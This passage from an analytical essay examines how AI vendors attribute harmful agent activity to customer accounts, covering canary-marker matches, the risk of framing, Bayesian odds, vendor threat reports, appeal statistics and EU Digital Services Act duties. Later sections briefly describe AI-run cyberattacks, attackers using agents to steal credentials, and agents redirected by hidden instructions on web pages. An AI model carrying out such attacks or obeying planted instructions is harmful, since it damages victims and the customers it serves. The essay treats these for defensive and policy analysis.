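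F is the chance that any particular innocent account is framed, whereas the 1 in 50 in the example is the share of matches that somebody planted. Framing can be extremely rare among accounts but still fairly common among matches. Suppose that each search covers 10,000 sessions from different accounts, one of them guilty, and always finds the guilty one. Even if F were only 1 in 490,000, about one match in 50 would be planted.

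Participants in Thompson and Newman's study seem to have found this hard to keep in mind. The expert told them that his figures covered only coincidence, but those who heard that the match was very strong evidence still thought a frame-up less likely than did those who heard that it was moderate evidence. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, but the same mistake was clearer in participants' judgements about laboratory errors.

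A statistic can also be accurate but not address the question in dispute. Jackson and Biedermann (2019), in *"Source" or "activity"*, warn that a sound DNA match probability may not be the most relevant one for a trial. It helps to establish whose DNA was found, but the dispute may be about what that person did. Similarly, a canary match can establish that the text was in a session when the dispute is about how it got there.

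### Adding independent evidence

In the invented example, 980 of the 1,000 matched accounts are guilty and 20 are innocent, so the odds of guilt are 49 to 1. The vendor could look for further evidence, such as whether the model's replies in the session match the messages the victim received. If those replies match for 80% of the guilty accounts and 4% of the framed ones, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds for an account with both kinds of evidence rise to 980 to 1. If the vendor suspended only these accounts, about one in 1,000 would be innocent.

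This protection would spare about 19 of the 20 innocent accounts from suspension, but 196 guilty ones would also escape it. An account whose replies did not match would still be about ten times as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the vendor could not simply clear it.

Multiplying the odds by 20 is correct only if the new evidence is independent of the canary match, meaning that finding one does not make the other more likely, either among guilty accounts or among framed ones. Two markers copied from the same source are not independent. Suppose a marked page contains both a random reference code and an invented product name, and somebody copies the whole page into an innocent account's session. The product name arrives with the code, so it is as likely to appear in a framed session as in a guilty one, and the odds stay at 49 to 1. An investigator who reasoned that only one unrelated session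 in a million would contain the name might wrongly raise the odds to 49 million to 1.

In 1999, after hearing a similar miscalculation, a British court wrongly convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. An expert witness put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at about 1 in 8,500, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Cuellar points out that squaring the figure assumes the deaths were independent. But brothers share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one baby this way may be more likely to lose another. The figure also made the prosecutor's fallacy more likely, because it left out how rarely mothers murder two of their children.

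A hidden flaw that affects all the evidence can limit how much it proves, however much there is. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled police identity parades in which each witness normally picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness at these has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

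After the first few witnesses at an identity parade agree, further agreement makes guilt less likely. Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times at a fair parade, but they would all pick the suspect about once in three times at a biased one. Ten identifications out of ten therefore suggest that the parade was biased.

Kaspersky's researchers were similarly suspicious of the perfect match between Olympic Destroyer and North Korean malware. But a perfect match is suspicious only if genuine evidence is usually imperfect. A vendor's log should preserve a random string exactly whether the account holder is guilty or framed, so an exact match is no reason to suspect planting.

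The value of the second piece of evidence also depends on whether the framer can produce it. If framers produced matching replies in half of their attempts instead of 4%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 1.6, and the odds would reach only 78 to 1. Records that a framer cannot influence are therefore stronger evidence than another marker from the same page.

### When nobody knows the framing rate

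Nobody knows how often people plant evidence. The published AI cases do not provide a rate, because none clearly involved framing and a successful frame-up would go unnoticed. One could object that putting a number on it therefore only makes a guess look precise, but Cuellar quotes forensic researchers who argue that an examiner who cannot assess the relevant probabilities cannot judge the strength of the evidence either.

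This is a good reason not to rely on a single figure. But a vendor that suspends accounts on a match alone is also assuming that framing is rare enough to ignore. It would be better to calculate the result for a range of framing rates and find the rate at which the decision would change.

| Share of matches that somebody planted | Innocent accounts per 1,000 suspended on a match alone | Innocent accounts per 1,000 suspended with independent evidence (likelihood ratio 20) |
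|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 50 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 6 |
| 1 in 4 | 250 | 16 |

Suppose a vendor will accept one innocent account in every 100 it suspends. It can act on a match alone only if no more than 1 in 100 matches are planted. With the independent evidence, it can act even if up to about one in six are planted. If the vendor is confident that the true share is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, it does not need a more exact figure, because the match and the independent evidence together are enough anywhere in that range, although the match alone might not be.

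Sometimes an unknown number doesn't affect the answer. In Cuellar's calculation for the zip case, her guess about how many other kinds of tab there were cancels out, though she worried that it might matter. A higher number raises the likelihood ratio and lowers the prior odds by the same factor, so the posterior odds stay at 1 to 5 million.

A vendor could narrow the range by investigating a random sample of its past matches. If it investigated 300 and found none planted, it could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of its past matches were planted, assuming its investigations would catch every planted match. If they would catch only half, the limit would be about 2%.

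The likelihood ratio of the second piece of evidence is also uncertain, and the vendor should vary it in the same way. If it were 5 instead of 20, the vendor could tolerate planting in only about one match in 21, rather than one in six.

Even a well-measured rate of framing could go out of date, because framers may respond to the vendor's policy. If the vendor started suspending accounts on a match alone, a business rival or harasser would gain more from planting evidence, and the rate would probably rise. The average rate may also understate the risk to some customers. A dissident whom somebody is already trying to silence is more likely to be framed than a typical account holder, so the same match should count for less against the dissident.

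## What should be established before an account is suspended?

A vendor that has estimated how likely an account is to be responsible must still decide how to respond. Lin argues that the kind of attribution needed depends on the decision. To stop an agent from sending scam messages, a vendor needs to know which session is producing them. To ban the customer permanently, it should also know that the customer, not a thief, was behind that session. A court needs to know which person to punish and what that person intended.

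### Standards from cyber attribution

Specialists in state hacking often divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, they work out how an intrusion happened technically. At the operational level, they use those details to understand the whole operation and the kind of attacker behind it. At the strategic level, they decide who was ultimately responsible and how to respond. A canary match is tactical evidence, so a vendor that suspends a customer on a match alone skips the operational question of whether the attack made sense for that customer.

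*A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, published in 2018 by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes five kinds of evidence: the attacker's habits, infrastructure, malware and apparent intent, and information from outside sources such as security companies. It also defines three levels of confidence. Analysts can claim high confidence only if the evidence puts the conclusion beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence requires clear and convincing evidence, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way, but significant gaps remain.

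By this standard, a canary match cannot support high confidence that a customer ran a harmful agent while framing or theft is still a reasonable explanation. Investigators can also easily claim low confidence by mistake, because several markers from one web page can make up more than half of a file but count as only one piece of evidence.

Companies and governments do not share one method for assessing evidence, so "high confidence" can mean different things in different reports. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some of the government accusations it examined mentioned evidence, and only a few stated how certain the government was.

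### Framing as one of several explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible culprit. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and every finding, then judges how well each finding fits each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the most evidence for it, because the same evidence often fits several explanations.

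In an invented case, a tutoring company uses an agent to answer customers' emails, while somebody else's agent sends false invoices to a hospital. The hospital's security team works with the police to put a canary in a reply to the fraudster, and the vendor finds that canary in one of the tutoring company's sessions.

| Finding | The customer ran the fraud | A thief used the account | Somebody framed the customer | The text arrived by accident |
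|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session contains the whole canary | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The account has a two-year record of ordinary tutoring work | Slight conflict | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The canary arrived in a stranger's email to the company's support address | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Possible |
| None of the account's sessions contains the false invoices | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
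| An anonymous complaint named the company before the vendor began its search | Possible | Possible | Fits | Conflicts |

The match that started the investigation fits all four explanations equally well, so it does not help the vendor choose between them. The third and fourth findings make it less likely that the customer or a thief was responsible. The early complaint favours framing over accident, because somebody seems to have known which company the search would find. An analyst who had left framing out of the table might have dismissed the complaint as a coincidence.

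The table does not prove that somebody framed the tutoring company. The company might, for example, have written the invoices with another vendor's model, which would explain why they are missing from this vendor's logs. The vendor could ask the company for its mail records and the hospital for the full history of the fraudulent conversation. If the fraudster's replies continued while the company's agent was switched off, the agent would be much less likely to have written them.

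Each entry is also a judgement, and a reviewer who already suspects the customer may judge too harshly. Counting the conflicts would be a mistake, since the missing invoices matter far more than two years of good behaviour. The method helps mainly by making the reviewer write down what would be different if the customer were innocent, and then look for it.

### What vendors publish about their evidence

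OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes accounts that wrote their prompts in Chinese, worked mostly during business hours in mainland China, and generated text that matched the posts and profiles of X accounts whose operators posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. Working hours and language are easy to imitate. The matching text is stronger evidence if the ChatGPT account produced it before it appeared on X, because an outsider could not have copied it from there. It connects the ChatGPT accounts to the X accounts, but it does not show which country the operators worked for.

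OpenAI distinguished what the operators wrote from what it could confirm. For instance, the operators had translated a letter to a US senator, but OpenAI did not know whether they had sent it. In a later investigation, OpenAI found that an X account had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI thought the overlap strengthened the impression of a connection, but called it "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

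Some of the evidence comes from operators' carelessness. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), users who had asked for help with malware posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups. OpenAI wrote that the accounts "appear to be affiliated" with those groups. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators had asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described how they tried to avoid exposure. For OpenAI's February report, investigators also looked outside the logs for public activity consistent with the tactics a user had described.

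These bans would be justified even if OpenAI was wrong about a link to China or to a particular criminal group, because the requests themselves broke its rules. The evidence is also safer to act on than a canary match, because it shows what the accounts asked the model to do rather than what an agent had read. However, someone who had stolen an account could have made the requests.

Anthropic used the strongest wording when it described, in November 2025, an espionage campaign against around 30 organisations in which agents did most of the work. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Forrester wanted Anthropic to list the techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. Such a list would have helped defenders compare the campaign with others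 but would not have let anyone check the link to China.

Google used the same phrase for a quite different claim. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) expressed "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a flaw in a system administration tool. The code contained long explanatory notes, a textbook style and an invented severity score. These are good reasons to think that a model helped write the code, but they would not identify the vendor or the account. Google did not think the model was its own Gemini. A reader who saw only the words "high confidence" could easily assume that Google had also identified who supplied the model or whose account was used.

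### Google's attribution of an automated attack

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it believed was the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish. The system, which Google's researchers named "exploit_agent", compared widely used software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors.

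Otto writes that the attribution is based on Russian-language comments in the code. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction for the user to enter API keys there instead of in a chat. Google did not name a group or a government.

This is weak evidence for the label "Russian-speaking hackers". Lazarus once planted Russian words in its code, and a modern language model could help an imitator avoid the mistranslations that gave Lazarus away. The note about API keys is somewhat better evidence than a stray Russian word, because it reads like a practical instruction to a colleague. Even if the note is genuine, it shows only which language the tool's makers or intended users understood, and someone else could have run the tool.

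Google was right to stop where it did, much as Talos had declined to name a culprit for the Olympic attack. Google may also have unpublished evidence, but an outsider could not confirm even the claim about language from the comments alone, because planted comments would look the same. The French targets add little evidence, since criminals and spies from many countries attack French websites.

Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, argues that a government that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack should publish enough evidence for others to check the accusation. Her reasoning also applies to companies, although a vendor has to protect its customers' data and may not want to teach attackers how it catches them. The vendor could instead show the full evidence to an independent reviewer. Unproven assumptions about attackers can also affect people who had nothing to do with the attack. Eichensehr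 notes that American judges deciding whether data breach victims could sue have assumed that unidentified hackers were criminals intent on fraud.

An attribution that names only a language or a country does not identify which account to suspend. The configuration file shows that the operators supplied API keys, so the vendors that issued those keys could have found the accounts they belonged to. The vendors would then have had to find out whether the hackers had opened those accounts or stolen the keys.

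### How many accounts vendors ban

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025. Investigators examined each network individually, but most bans at a large vendor could not get the same attention.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Its January 2026 edition reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. The table compares the latest figures with those in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 edition of the same page.

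| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded | Success rate of appeals | Successful appeals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 10.6% figure covers only people who appealed, and there were about 29 bans for every appeal, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic bans accounts wrongly. If everyone else was wrongly banned at the same rate, there were about 1.2 million mistakes, or about one in ten bans. If nobody else was, there were 42,000, or one in 270. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, but above 42,000, because some innocent people will have given up, opened another account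 or not known that they could appeal.

Reviewers also make mistakes. They may restore a guilty customer's account or reject an innocent customer's appeal, and a vendor may give a customer a second chance after a correct ban. Some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period. The rise in the success rate of appeals between 2025 and 2026 could therefore mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at correcting them.

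Framing makes these figures even less informative. If a framed customer appeals, the reviewer might find the planted marker in the log and uphold the ban. The published figures would then include a failed appeal, just as they would for a guilty customer. If framing became more common and reviewers didn't notice, the error rate would rise while the success rate of appeals fell.

Most of Anthropic's bans may have little to do with attribution. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists the reasons for bans as repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service. A ban for being in an unsupported location raises different questions from a ban for running a scam agent. To find the error rate for bans like the one for running a scam agent, a vendor would have to reinvestigate a random sample of them, including those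 that nobody appealed, using people who had not seen the first decision.

Anthropic also requires customers to log in with the banned account before they can open the appeal form. This sensibly stops strangers from appealing on someone's behalf. But a thief may have changed the login details and locked out the real owner, so the customers with the best grounds for an appeal could find it hardest to make one.

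### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store information for their users to explain any suspension or other restriction they impose because a user's content is illegal or breaks their terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, the rule involved, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. The requirement does not apply to high-volume deceptive commercial content, an exception that might cover some scam agents.

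A framed customer needs to know the date, the session and the type of conduct behind a suspension. Someone told only that they broke the usage policy cannot point out that the suspicious text came from a stranger's email. Disclosing these details is in tension with the canary protocol of Chocron and colleagues, which keeps the attribution request confidential from the operator. A vendor could probably meet both needs by revealing these details but keeping the combination of signals secret.

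Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to an online platform about a suspension, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, so the platform cannot leave it entirely to software.

Article 23 requires a platform to temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after warning them. The platform must also stop processing notices and complaints, for a time, from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This second rule should help against a harasser who sends dozens of baseless reports, but it would do little against a framer who sends one convincing report with a genuine canary match attached, because a single report isn't frequent and this one isn't manifestly unfounded.

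Whether these duties apply to an AI vendor depends on the product. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Articles 20 and 23 exempt most small companies and cover only online platforms, which also make that information available to the public. Anthropic accepts that the Act covers certain features of Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes action against accounts, a route for users to report problems, and web address blocks that an outside search provider applies at Anthropic's direction.

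The three duties are less certain to apply to an API account. The vendor returns the model's output to the customer without publishing it, so the vendor has a good argument that it is not an online platform, even if the customer's agent then posts the output on a public website. A social network or code-hosting site publishes what its users upload and is far more likely to owe all three duties. An innocent business could therefore have stronger rights against the website where its agent posted than against the vendor that shut the agent down by suspending the account. Outside the EU, the business would probably have to rely on its contract and whatever appeal the vendor offers.

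### Matching the action to the evidence

Anthropic lists a warning, a suspension and a termination as possible responses to a violation. Several milder responses can stop an agent or protect the evidence before the vendor has decided who is to blame. The table combines practices and rules from different sources, ordered by how much each action would harm an innocent customer and how easily the vendor could undo it. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

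| Action | What to establish first | Harm if the customer is innocent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | A credible complaint with a time and a description of the harm | Some loss of privacy | Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep logs for a limited time |
| Limit the rate of model calls | A match, or another specific reason to suspect the account | Slower service | Chocron and colleagues include throttling among the responses to a match |
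| Pause a session or key | A plausible link to serious harm that is still going on | Hours of lost service | Fedora removed a contributor's privileges before it knew who was to blame |
| Suspend the account | The session caused the harm, and framing, theft and hijacking are all unlikely | Weeks of lost service, and possibly lost customers | Anthropic reviews bans on appeal, and Article 17 requires reasons |
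| Refer to the police | Evidence of a serious crime, with the remaining doubts stated | An investigation that the vendor cannot call off | Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, on threats to life or safety |

The vendor should **preserve logs** before contacting the customer. Anthropic lets most banned individual customers log in to export their data or delete their account. An innocent customer could use the export to prepare an appeal, but a guilty one could delete the account. The vendor needs its own copy either way. It should keep records that might clear the customer as well as those that might implicate them, including login history, the creation of new keys and the route by which suspicious text reached the model.

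A **rate limit** is suitable when the vendor has a match but cannot yet tell whether the session did any harm. It slows an attacker who depends on volume, such as a scammer working through thousands of targets, but an innocent tutoring company might hardly notice it. It does little to stop an agent that can do serious damage in a few calls, for example by deleting a company's files.

A pause should be as narrow as the vendor can make it. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, describes a case from Google in which an intruder used an exposed GitHub token to enter a victim's cloud account. The intruder switched on AI services there, set up tools for reaching models and asked for more computing power. The harmful activity came from the victim's account, so a vendor that looked only at the account would have blamed the victim. Cancelling the stolen token and the new AI services would have stopped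 the intruder, while closing the whole account would also have shut down the victim's legitimate work.

The network address might not have revealed such a theft. In another campaign, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attackers' traffic came from the victim's own addresses and so appeared legitimate. A familiar address is therefore weak evidence that the customer was responsible. A sudden change in the account's activity, such as its first use of an AI service, may be more informative.

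Suspension requires the most work from the vendor. The vendor should confirm that the harm happened and that the model's output, not only its input, matches that harm. It should also check whether someone else was using the account and whether a hidden instruction had redirected the agent. At least one important piece of evidence should come from a source a framer could not have influenced, such as the victim's own copy of the messages. The customer should have a chance to explain before a temporary pause becomes a long suspension, because they may hold evidence the vendor has not seen.

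If the vendor concludes that the customer was careless rather than malicious, it may still have to keep the agent offline until the customer fixes the problem, because an agent that obeys hidden instructions on web pages is dangerous whoever owns it. In that case, the vendor should tell the customer that it is restricting an unsafe agent and is not accusing them of an attack.

**A referral to the police** can come before the vendor has ruled out framing. Article 18 requires a hosting service to report promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, and waiting could make the report too late. A referral is also sometimes the only way to identify the person behind an account, because the police can obtain records from banks, phone companies and email providers.

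In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, 12,614 of them because an image matched a database of known child abuse material. Such a match is excellent evidence about the image, but not about who uploaded it. A referral should make that difference clear to whoever receives it. The vendor should list the explanations it has not ruled out, and should not present the account holder as the culprit just because that is the only name it has.

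### Speed and the rewards of framing

Waiting for better evidence can allow serious harm. In the campaign that SiliconANGLE describes, attackers used a group of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours, so a week-long investigation would have prevented none of those thefts.

How sure a vendor needs to be before it pauses an account depends on how much harm the pause could cause and how much it could prevent. Suppose a pause would cost an innocent customer £200 an hour and the attack is costing its victims £10,000 an hour. Pausing does more good than harm if the chance that the account is responsible is above 200 / (200 + 10,000), or about 2%. If the agent is only sending junk messages that cost their recipients £50 an hour in total, the chance has to be above 80%. A vendor can therefore be right to pause an account that is probably innocent if the harm is severe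 and the pause is short.

The same 2% would not justify a suspension. Pausing the account has already stopped whatever part of the attack relied on it. The only remaining benefit of a suspension is to prevent future harm, while the damage to an innocent customer grows every day. The pause gives the vendor time to investigate, and the vendor should need much better evidence to extend it than to begin it.

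Suspension may also hurt a determined attacker less than it hurts an innocent business. Google's May report describes criminals who register accounts automatically and replace them as they go. It also describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Gemini to work out how to operate a victim's phone. Its operators can send it a new API key if the old one stops working. They would lose little if Google closed one account, whereas a tutoring company with one account and one agent might lose most of its income.

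Automatic suspension after a match also rewards framing. Suppose a business rival gains £5,000 for every day a competitor's agent is offline. If a match leads to a 30-day suspension while the competitor waits for an appeal, framing the competitor is worth £150,000. If it leads to a two-hour pause and a proper review, framing is worth about £400, and the review might uncover the planted evidence and lead investigators to the rival. A faster review would reduce the £150,000 gain, but a better test for markers would not.

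Even short pauses can become harassment if someone can cause one every day. After a review finds that a match was planted, the vendor should require stronger evidence before pausing the same customer again and investigate who benefits from the false matches. It should still include the customer in future searches, because a thief could later take over the account.
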